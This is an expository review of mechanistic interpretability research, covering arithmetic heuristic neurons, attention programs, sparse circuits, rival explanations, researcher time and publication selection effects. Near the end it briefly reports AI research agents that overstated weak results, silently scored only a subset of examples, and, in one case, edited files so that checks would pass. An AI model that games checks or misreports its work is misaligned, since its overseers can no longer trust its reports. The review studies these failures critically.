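Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 8B has no single algorithm for arithmetic. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers, and that most of these responded to simple numerical patterns. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others depend on whether an input is even, or whether the two inputs are equal. On "226 − 68 =", many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer.

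If the model is this "bag of heuristics", disabling the neurons for one pattern should mainly harm prompts with that pattern. Experiments confirmed this. Accuracy on matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. The researchers had also suspected that the model made mistakes when too few heuristics applied, but the prompts it got wrong had more heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right. On the prompts it got wrong, though, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker.

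An explanation of this kind can fit too easily. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic, but they had chosen the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons. A match required only 60% overlap, and one neuron could match several heuristics.

Neurons that look like heuristics may also be parts of an algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* divides its 28 addition neurons into groups, each of which responds to the sum with a fixed period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron with period 2 responds to whether the sum is odd or even, which would count as a heuristic under Nikankin's scheme. But the groups together could identify the sum exactly.

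How a circuit is described affects how well we should expect the model to handle new problems. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the general addition circuit is a reason to expect Llama to handle unseen sums, as long as the circuit continues to control its answers. A bag of heuristics is a weaker reason, because the heuristics might work poorly on a new sum. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows that a model may contain both heuristics and an exact computation.

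Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a set of neurons that Llama 3 models use for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. The models got some problems right in one format and wrong in another. Copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of these errors in addition and subtraction. They infer that the errors come from how the neurons activate, not from a separate circuit for each format. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, in which case they could correct the output whatever had caused the error.

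### Programs that replace attention patterns

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) expresses its explanations of attention heads as Python functions. Each function takes a text and returns a complete attention pattern, so it makes a numerical prediction for any new input. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, writes a function from examples of a head's attention on simple stories, then revises it once based on where the function did well and badly.

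The score is the overlap between the predicted and real patterns, which is the sum of the smaller weight in each pair divided by the sum of the larger weight in each pair. If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4 (invented figures), the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%.

The team generated 1,664 programs across four models, one per head, then gave each head the best-fitting program from the whole collection. They report that fewer than 1,000 programs were enough for the heads of GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B, presumably because many heads can share a program. The average overlap was 69%, 74% and 79% respectively, although the paper's appendix gives only 61% and 67% for the first two models. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the successful programs are simple, and a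 large share of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first token.

While the model runs, a program can also replace the attention pattern it describes. Hayes and colleagues replaced the patterns of a quarter of the heads, starting with the best fits, and perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token) rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before they had replaced the patterns of a tenth of the heads.

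Deleting the heads is a more informative comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, this did more damage than replacing them with the programs. In TinyLlama, however, it made no difference up to about a quarter of the heads, so these replacements don't show that the programs capture anything the model needs. The researchers suspect that many of the easiest heads to imitate contribute little. The programs also explain only where a head attends, not what it writes.

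### Explaining a circuit node by node

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers to be easier to explain. During training on Python code, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They searched for the smallest circuit for each task, treating every neuron and every channel of an attention head as a separate node. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

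One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A "quote type" neuron produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the quote detector's signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
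3. The head uses the quote type signal as its value and copies it to the final position, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This explanation predicts the effect of changing each weight, and it would be wrong if the circuit failed at the task when run alone or if the model could perform the task without it. In experiments, small circuits like this one performed their tasks with every other node fixed at its average value, and removing them from the full model severely damaged performance.

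A second explanation correctly predicted two kinds of mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets produce an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40 (invented figures), so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake.

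The main drawback of these sparse models is that they are not the models people use. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to explain frontier models completely. However, they also trained one sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the signal for quote type in the sparse model and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark. This is early evidence that the two models can share a mechanism.

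### Different subgraphs with the same mechanism

Discovery algorithms produce subgraphs, so it matters whether different subgraphs require different explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 circuits from a copying task in Pythia models, varying how common the words were. Circuits found with rare words differed from those found with common words slightly more than circuits from repeated runs on similar words differed from one another. This could have meant that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

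The researchers took the edges that appeared in every condition and added those found with only one group of words. The added edges helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with that group, depending on the model, which suggests that they are not specialised. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three repeated runs, so most seem to be accidents of the search.

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to either copy a word or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference. However, the circuits combine all token positions and don't separate the features inside a component, so they could hide some specialisation in a head that does different jobs at different positions, like head 1.4 in the docstring model.

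*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task. A large model has so many possible subgraphs that some will produce nearly identical outputs. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between those outputs don't change the prediction. So finding another faithful subgraph is not enough to reject an existing explanation.

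### Different explanations of the same circuit

Méloux and colleagues examined the opposite problem using networks small enough that they could test every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subgraphs of it that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each subgraph's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 per subgraph.

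Even a single neuron can be ambiguous. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both of its inputs are off, 0.6 when one is on, and 1.4 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if only those above 1 do.

Starting from a candidate algorithm and matching it to a network can fail to show which algorithm the network uses. In one experiment, researchers tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so this causal test could not identify the right one.

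It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The number of explanations rose steeply as the networks grew, but fell as they learned more tasks at once, up to about four. Language models are much larger but also perform many tasks. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from small random variations, so researchers can't use new inputs to separate the rival explanations. In GPT-2 small, Kissane's team could use new prompts to separate rival explanations of the position signal in the indirect object circuit.

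Preferring the simplest explanation also failed to single one out in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only valid one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, researchers should state what an explanation is for, such as predicting a model's mistakes or controlling its answers, and judge it by how well it does that.

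Méloux and colleagues give an example from a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics warned that swapping activations along learned directions can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the model works. Defenders replied, among other things, that they could still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour. Both sides can be right, because a method that reliably controls the model's answers may do so through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

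This reply works best when the rival explanations agree on every input that matters. Someone who only wants to change Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento can use the Texas and California features without knowing whether another grouping would also work. But predicting whether Llama will add unfamiliar numbers correctly requires choosing between explanations that agree on the sums already tested.

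## Researcher time and how often it yields an insight

Choosing between rival explanations requires further experiments, and researchers rarely report how long this work takes. Of the few published figures, some measure computer time and others measure a person's time. The best-known estimates of a person's time come from one team at Anthropic.

### Search time and the hand-made circuits

The most precise time figure is for the automated search. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the indirect object task in 8 minutes on one A100 GPU. The run was small, using 50 sentences from a single template and treating each attention head as one node instead of splitting it into query, key and value inputs. It returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the circuit previously found by hand. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the model's edges sometimes took several hours. The researchers didn't expect such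 large circuits to matter much in practice, but they needed them to compare algorithms across a wide range of thresholds.

The 8 minutes cover one run at one threshold. Before that run, someone had to choose the behaviour, write two sets of prompts and pick a metric, and Wang's team had already done most of that for this task. An analyst with a new task would probably need several runs, because ACDC's results depend heavily on the threshold and the metric. Even several runs take little computing time on a model as small as GPT-2, and the gradient-based methods need far less.

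There seem to be no comparable figures for the work of explaining a circuit. The studies of indirect objects, docstrings, year comparison and Chinchilla describe their experiments in detail, but apparently none of them states how many hours the researchers spent. Wang's team skipped several checks for lack of time, but that doesn't tell us how much time they spent. The pronoun study comes closest to giving a figure, since it came out of a weekend hackathon. Conmy and colleagues say only that the earlier circuits took "considerable effort and intuition". Without a figure for the manual work, we can't calculate what share of it ACDC saves.

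### Where the two-hour estimate comes from

The usual estimate for analyzing an attribution graph is one to two hours. It appears to come from Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote in March 2025 that a trained eye can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. They added that this applies when the method works, and that follow-up experiments can take more time. Anthropic also gave a looser estimate at the time, saying it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Both figures seem to be researchers' impressions of their own work rather than timed measurements.

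Others have repeated the estimate without its conditions. Patel and colleagues cite it as the time needed to "fully" annotate a graph, which is a bigger job than seeing the overall picture. In the 15 human-annotated graphs they used for comparison, people had sorted an average of 34 features per graph into about seven groups, while graphs pruned to the same level have around 585 features. If an annotation took two hours, people would have spent about three and a half minutes on each of the 34 features. Covering all 585 in the same time would leave about 12 seconds for each. Two hours is therefore a plausible time for finding the main path through a graph while leaving most of its features unlabelled.

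The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* (2025), which presents an early version of Birardi and Paulo's labelling method, gives a similar figure. It quotes "~2 hours for an experienced circuit tracer" from a video podcast by Neuronpedia, a website where people generate and annotate attribution graphs. The estimate may not be independent, since Neuronpedia has worked with Anthropic's researchers on these tools.

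The post's author, who was still developing an approach, printed out the activations for the Dallas graph and annotated them by hand over several days. The author was also looking for a way to automate the job, so this isn't a clean measure of a beginner's speed. Still, the shorter estimates are for experts, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes some time to learn.

### What counts as a satisfying insight

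The best-known success rate also comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. They developed the method and also judged whether it had worked, and they don't define "satisfying". They seem to have chosen the prompts themselves, as examples of behaviours they wanted to understand, so the rate might be quite different on a random sample of Haiku's conversations. They don't say how many prompts they tried, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

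Surprise may have been part of the team's standard for an insight, in which case a graph that correctly showed an obvious mechanism might not have counted. The team asked whether their case studies had revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed. They answered yes, but call this answer subjective because they hadn't formally recorded their predictions in advance or made a blinded comparison. They also say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so a graph could count as an insight while leaving most of the computation unexplained.

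The paper also reports that the team found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems. This rate is narrower than the other one, because finding such a feature doesn't explain how the model wrote the line. A poem without one isn't necessarily a failure of the method either, because the model may not have planned that rhyme. The two rates therefore don't show that attribution graphs work twice as well on poetry as on other prompts.

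Other groups have since tried the method on small open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes results from five organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The graphs were generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts, but the behaviours were often less exciting than Haiku's. In many cases, error nodes blocked the important circuits. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, though that figure doesn't measure how many were explained.

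Two examples from the survey show why a success rate would be hard to define. The first is a fairly clear success. In a sentence that begins "Because the suspect changed the file", the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing them changes how the model continues the sentence.

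The other example is harder to score. When a prompt calls for a rhyme with "bent", some active features promote words that end in "-ent", but others promote words that end in "-en" or "-es". The models might combine several rough rules, or the transcoder might have split one rule into badly fitting pieces. Researchers could disagree about whether this graph is a success, because its features are readable but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

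Patel and colleagues reviewed ten graphs from their automated search and found two interesting. This rate isn't comparable with the other rate, a quarter, because a language model had chosen the ten graphs from 1,000 as the most promising, and "interesting" is a lower standard than a tested explanation. With only ten graphs, the result is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% for graphs chosen this way.

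A low success rate also limits what researchers can conclude when they find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some dangerous reasoning lies behind a model's answer, and that a graph would reveal it one time in four (both figures are invented for this example). If the graph shows nothing suspicious, the chance falls only to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think their method could sometimes catch such problems, but that a failure to find any should only slightly reduce concern about a model.

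### The cost of one explanation

At two hours per graph and one success in four, a researcher needs an average of eight hours to reach a satisfying insight. Reading 1,000 graphs would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and would yield around 250 insights. Patel and colleagues' automatic method could label 1,000 small graphs for roughly $50, or 1,000 graphs of about 585 features for roughly $600.

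The eight-hour figure assumes that failures take as long as successes, but the original estimate covers only the graphs on which the method works. If a success takes s hours, a failure takes f hours, and p is the share of graphs that succeed, then on average:

hours per insight = s + f × (1 − p) / p

With p at one quarter, there are three failures for every success, so the time an analyst spends on failures matters more than the time spent on the success itself. The table keeps s at two hours:

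| Time spent on each failed graph | Hours per insight |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 |
| 2 hours | 8 |
| 4 hours | 14 |

Any of these could be realistic. An analyst may see within minutes that error nodes cover the important words, and give up. A graph that contains the right features but is too complicated to summarise could take much longer than a successful one, because the analyst has no obvious stopping point.

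The calculation also leaves out most of a research project. The analyst first has to train the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues say takes significant resources but is worthwhile over many prompts. The analyst then has to design interventions, which in the Anthropic studies typically meant trying an intervention at different layers and using the layer with the largest effect. Checking the labels also takes time, especially on subjects where, unlike in two-digit addition, the analyst can't test every possible input.

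Explaining a behaviour also takes more than one graph. *The Circuits Research Landscape* compares a graph to a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Reading ten graphs of different sums to look for a common method would take an analyst about 20 hours, not counting time spent on failed hypotheses or writing up the result.

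The work on rhymes shows that the total researcher time can far exceed the time spent on the first reading. Lindsey's team found evidence of planning by tracing graphs and changing features, but Patel and colleagues note that two separate papers, one in 2025 and one in 2026, were devoted to fully characterising this planning.

The $50 leaves out even more, because it pays only for labels, and a person still has to decide which of the 1,000 labelled graphs contain an insight. If reviewing each of the ten selected graphs took two hours, each of the two interesting ones would have taken ten hours of review to find, slightly more than the eight hours for reading graphs by hand. The review was probably faster than that, since the features already had labels. The search also covered 1,000 passages that nobody had picked for their interest. So far, the clearest benefit of cheap labels is that researchers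 can look at many more prompts. It is less clear that each discovery takes them less time.

### Whether the bottleneck has moved

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues saw patching as the time-consuming step, and manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours. Their algorithm did the patching for a small model in minutes. Three years later, Patel and colleagues described the manual grouping of features as the bottleneck, and cut its cost to cents. Chenhao Tan thinks the difficulty now lies in reviewing agents' work, which would be the next shift in the bottleneck.

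The evidence only partly supports this sequence. Automatic labels can replace a person's reading of a graph only if they reveal the mechanism. The labels from Patel's team revealed it for state capitals but hardly ever for addition, where a person would still have to work out the explanation. On tasks like addition, checking can't yet be the main bottleneck, because there is no adequate explanation to check.

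Lindsey and colleagues expect the hardest part to be thinking of the right hypothesis, especially as models become more capable and their behaviour more complex. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can often test it with simpler tools. The time needed to find a mechanism depends on the number of guesses multiplied by the time each takes to test. If a researcher would otherwise need five guesses and each takes a day to test, a graph that identifies the right one immediately saves four days.

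By the same reasoning, automation could make testing the bottleneck. A language model can quickly propose 50 plausible hypotheses, but if each still takes a day to test, finding the right one could take longer than before. Automated hypotheses save time only if they are usually good or if testing becomes quick too.

Some tests already take little researcher time. In Arora's study, for example, automatic judging of replies exposed misleading safety labels. But Khan's study found that agents are less reliable at deciding which test to run, so a reviewer has to check the choice of test as well as its result. There seem to be no published figures for how long that takes.

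A direct way to measure the savings would be to give analysts a random set of prompts, half with automatic labels and half without, and record the time they spend on each one, including those they abandon. Other researchers could then score the analysts' explanations by how well they predict the results of interventions chosen in advance.

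## Selection effects and unreported failures

Even if every paper on circuits is accurate, the papers together can give a false impression of how well circuit analysis works. Researchers choose which task to study, which prompts to use, which components to discuss and which results to publish, and each choice can favour success. The choices need not be dishonest, and much of the evidence for their effects comes from the researchers' own accounts.

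### Tasks under the streetlight

Wang's team described their work on indirect objects as "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers pick tasks they expect to be able to explain, which favours easy ones. The team warned that their task probably doesn't represent how hard models are to interpret in general, or the behaviours people might most want to understand.

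The team chose a crisp, algorithmic task partly because a task with discrete steps is more likely to rely on discrete components, and the model is more likely to perform it with one circuit than with several. They suspected that most behaviours instead consist of many correlations and rules of thumb spread across the model. They also wanted evidence that mechanistic interpretability of large models "wasn't doomed", and an easy task was a reasonable choice for that purpose.

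This preference became part of the standard workflow. Conmy and colleagues write that researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit is easier to interpret than the mixture behind a vague one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that tasks selected this way give a misleading idea of how difficult interpretation is, and that work on arbitrary circuits has gone less well. Their co-authors include Conmy, Heimersheim, Lindsey and Nanda, who produced some of the successes.

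Studying one task at a time can also make components look more specialised than they are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that disabling the heads and MLP layers in one task's circuit harms performance on an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit. A researcher who measured only the first task might conclude that the components serve only that task.

### Prompts on which the method works

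Lindsey and colleagues say that the examples in their paper are success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They also report that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about one prompt in four, but a reader who looks only at the diagrams will see only the successes.

One research team tried to choose its case studies before running validation experiments. If a team instead tested many candidates and kept those that passed, it would report only passed tests, even if its method were unreliable. Choosing first prevents this only if the team also reports any chosen cases that fail.

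Studies of attention heads usually take their prompts from templates or topics on which the model does well, which hides how poorly a circuit may explain the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in circuits for indirect object identification from three automated methods and in the one made by hand. With mean ablation, the circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

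The rarity of mistakes explains at most part of why circuits reproduce them less often than right answers. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a Gemma model got 38.4% of the prompts used for circuit discovery wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because mistakes tend to be close calls, where a small change can change the answer. When Zhang's team compared mistakes with equally close right answers, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but gaps remained in every indirect object circuit they tested. They couldn't run the test on year comparison because GPT-2 small's top answer there is always valid.

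### Components without an explanation

In their docstring study, Heimersheim and Janiak list heads they left uninvestigated. They noticed that replacing head 2.2's output improved the model's performance and compared the head to the negative heads in the indirect object circuit, but left it for later. They also saw heads 0.0 and 0.1 write relevant information at the position of the right answer, but didn't study them in detail.

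These heads affect performance, since the full model did much better without 0.0 and 2.2. The explanation covers only the heads whose roles were identified, so the final diagram looks simpler than the model is.

Readable components may also be atypical. OpenAI's sparse transformers were trained to be easy to explain. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by one of the researchers behind them, acknowledges that the neurons and connections in the team's chosen circuits are often easy to understand, but that randomly selected ones are generally much less so.

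Selecting heads by their attention patterns can also pick out the wrong ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) covers 12 combinations of task and model. Disabling some heads that had the expected pattern did not affect performance on the task, and disabling others improved it. A study that showed only attention patterns could have presented both kinds of head as parts of the mechanism.

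### Failures and changes of direction

*Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that researchers are less likely to report or publish negative results, which can make others too optimistic about progress on a topic. Circuit analysis has at least one well-documented failure. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They chose the problem because they expected many neurons to contribute to the computation, whereas nearly all earlier studies had relied on a few components performing most of it.

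They traced the information through the model. The first two attention layers combine the parts of the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later heads carry it to the end of the prompt. But they couldn't explain how the MLP layers do the lookup. One hypothesis was that the first few of these layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, and the rest look up the code. In that case, a simple classifier trained on some athletes shouldn't be able to predict the sport of others from the coding layers. But its accuracy improved throughout those layers, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis.

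Nanda and colleagues had essentially given up on explaining how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays after six or seven person-months of full-time work. They suggest that there was little structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict George Brett's sport, so the model has to memorise each answer, and it may have no readable intermediate steps. The indirect object task, by contrast, has a rule that works for almost any pair of names. Success on that kind of task is weak evidence that the same methods will explain memorised knowledge.

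The series reports a failure but leaves out the details of others. It mentions toy models that memorised random labels and were no easier to interpret, without describing those experiments. A reader asked about them and later wrote that the team had omitted them because the results were all negative.

By the end of 2025, the same group had changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the group was disappointed by progress in fully reverse-engineering networks, "from both us and others". They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately a few features could reproduce a model's activations. In hindsight, they learned little from these scores about whether the features were useful, and more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data,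 which turned out to be mostly false. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tying research to objective tasks that connect to specific safety goals.

This is evidence of one team's experience, not a measured failure rate. The group still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed, and says incomplete methods have led to real discoveries. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is more hopeful, because the circuits in sparse transformers are far simpler than the indirect object circuit and often take only a day to understand. But it also describes an incentive against careful work, since nobody wants to write a paper that applies a stricter test if the result may look no more impressive than earlier circuits.

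Peer review can correct only some of this, because reviewers never see the projects that nobody submits. They can request changes to the papers they read, as when a conference's programme chairs asked Wang's team for a more critical discussion of the indirect object study's limitations and better support for its claims.

### Ten circuits out of how many?

Suppose researchers have published convincing explanations of ten circuits. If they attempted 12, the method usually works, but if they attempted 200, it works 5% of the time and someone with a new behaviour to explain should expect to fail.

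The number of attempts also affects how far we should trust the ten. Suppose that whenever researchers miss the real mechanism, there is a 4% chance that they find a wrong explanation that passes their tests anyway. More failed searches then produce more convincing mistakes (all figures are invented):

| Attempts | Share that led to a published circuit | Expected number of wrong explanations among the ten |
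|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 200 | 5% | 7.9 |

The ten papers could look the same in all three cases. Better tests can partly make up for not knowing the number of attempts. If they cut the 4% chance to 0.5%, only about one of the ten explanations would be wrong even after 200 attempts. There seem to be no estimates of either this chance or the number of attempts for real circuits.

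### Circuits as answer keys

Selection effects carry over into later work when researchers test new methods against published circuits. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against circuits found by hand, although they doubted the accuracy of those circuits, partly because the researchers who found them often reported gaps in their own understanding. The indirect object circuit, as encoded for the comparison, has 1,041 edges, so there are many places where it could be wrong.

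When algorithms are scored against a hand-made circuit, errors in that circuit can make a worse algorithm score higher. Suppose a model uses 100 edges, and the hand-made circuit contains 80 of them plus 20 that don't matter. An algorithm that found the true circuit would appear to have 20 false positives and 20 omissions, while one that reproduced the hand-made circuit, mistakes included, would get a perfect score.

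Known circuits can also influence the choice of settings. ACDC recovered several circuits well only with particular metrics and corrupted prompts. A researcher studying a new task has no known circuit to use in checking which settings work. If the known circuits are mostly ones in which a few components account for most of the behaviour, good scores on them are also weak evidence of how well a method works on behaviours like factual recall.

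A result that differs from the earlier finding used to check it is hard to interpret. Where Goodfire's features for year comparison differ from the mechanism that Hanna's team described, the original study may have missed something, or the transcoder may divide the mechanism differently.

Researchers now test AI agents on the same few circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the agent's underlying model had memorised much of the indirect object circuit. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had research agents replicate published findings, including the indirect object, docstring, year-comparison and pronoun circuits. In the indirect object replication, an agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's, which means the wrong name scored slightly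 higher than the right one. The researchers suspect that the agent may have relied on its memory of published work.

Faithfulness scores don't require a hand-made reference circuit, but they can also rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of candidate circuits on four language-model tasks, including indirect objects and docstrings. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit that behaved worse ranked higher on the usual KL-divergence score. The compiled circuits that Khan and colleagues use avoid faulty reference circuits, but only for very simple models.

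### What convenient examples can establish

Biologists also choose what they study for convenience. Fruit flies are cheap to keep and breed quickly, and research on them has revealed mechanisms that many other animals share. Similarly, work on the indirect object circuit produced path patching, revealed backup heads and showed how the choice of replacement activations can mislead an analyst. These lessons don't depend on the task being typical.

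Biologists had to check which findings from flies hold in other species, and some don't. Circuit researchers still have to make the same check across language models. Induction heads have turned up in many models, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that different models can rely mainly on entirely different kinds of heads for the same task.

Lindsey and colleagues defend their examples as "existence proofs". One well-tested poem is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, no matter how many other poems the team tried. They also compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. Both arguments are sound for showing that a mechanism exists. But they also write in the introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses several internal reasoning steps, and a selection of successes can't support a claim about frequency.

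### Making selection visible

The most direct remedy is to report every attempt, as *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* does for all 12 of its combinations. In one of its models, OLMoE 1B-7B, heads that attend to the previous token mattered most on three of four tasks. On one of the three, sequence continuation, disabling them lowered accuracy by 57.6 percentage points, while disabling the heads selected for that task lowered it by 1.7. On the fourth task, which involves indirect objects, disabling the previous token heads improved performance. If the paper had covered only the other three tasks, these heads would have looked like the model's main mechanism for everything.

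Researchers would need to agree on what counts as an attempt, since a ten-minute look at a graph isn't comparable to seven months of work. They could start a log when someone first runs a discovery method on a behaviour, and record the time spent and the reason for stopping.

Another remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned tests before running an experiment. This lets readers distinguish predictions from explanations that researchers devised after seeing the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration for AI research, where publishing venues didn't require it at the time. Researchers in other fields generally recommend it, though it can cause stress and lengthen projects.

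*Rigor in AI* points out that preregistration is needed only for research that tests hypotheses, not for research that generates them. Much of circuit analysis generates hypotheses, because researchers use the results of each round of patching to choose the next. A team could therefore explore freely, then commit to the prompts, type of ablation and measure before running one final test.

Analysts could estimate a meaningful success rate by sampling prompts at random. If they explained 10 of 40 sampled prompts (invented figures), the true rate would probably lie between about 14% and 40%. That range is wide, but it would apply to a known set of prompts rather than to the ones that interested the team. Automatic labelling, as in Patel's search of 1,000 graphs, could make larger samples practical, provided people review a random selection of the graphs and not only the highest-ranked.

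A purely random sample can miss rare but important cases. A random sample of 200 prompts from Zhang's test set would contain only about two of GPT-2 small's mistakes. Researchers who want to explain both successes and failures should sample from each separately.

More researchers could also publish their negative results. *Position* (2024) argues for this in machine learning. It notes that ecology and pharmacology have had journals devoted to negative results, and that publication bias is linked to more false positives. A failure is most useful to others when the report describes what the team tried. *Fact Finding* ruled out specific hypotheses, but it doesn't prove that factual recall is impossible to explain. It also acknowledges that 1,500 facts were few for a study of five MLP layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

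Checking code and data can reveal selection that a paper doesn't mention. Bai and colleagues built an agent that reads a project's report and reruns its experiments, and tried it on 30 interpretability projects, ten of them by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. In one, a research agent had calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without reporting that it had done so. The full dataset gave a better score, 0.72 instead of 0.66, so using the subset hadn't inflated the result, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that.

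The checking agent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. It also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files so that they would pass. The agent can examine only what researchers have kept. It may be able to tell from the code that a team used 20 examples from a larger dataset, but not that the team tried five other tasks first and deleted the results.
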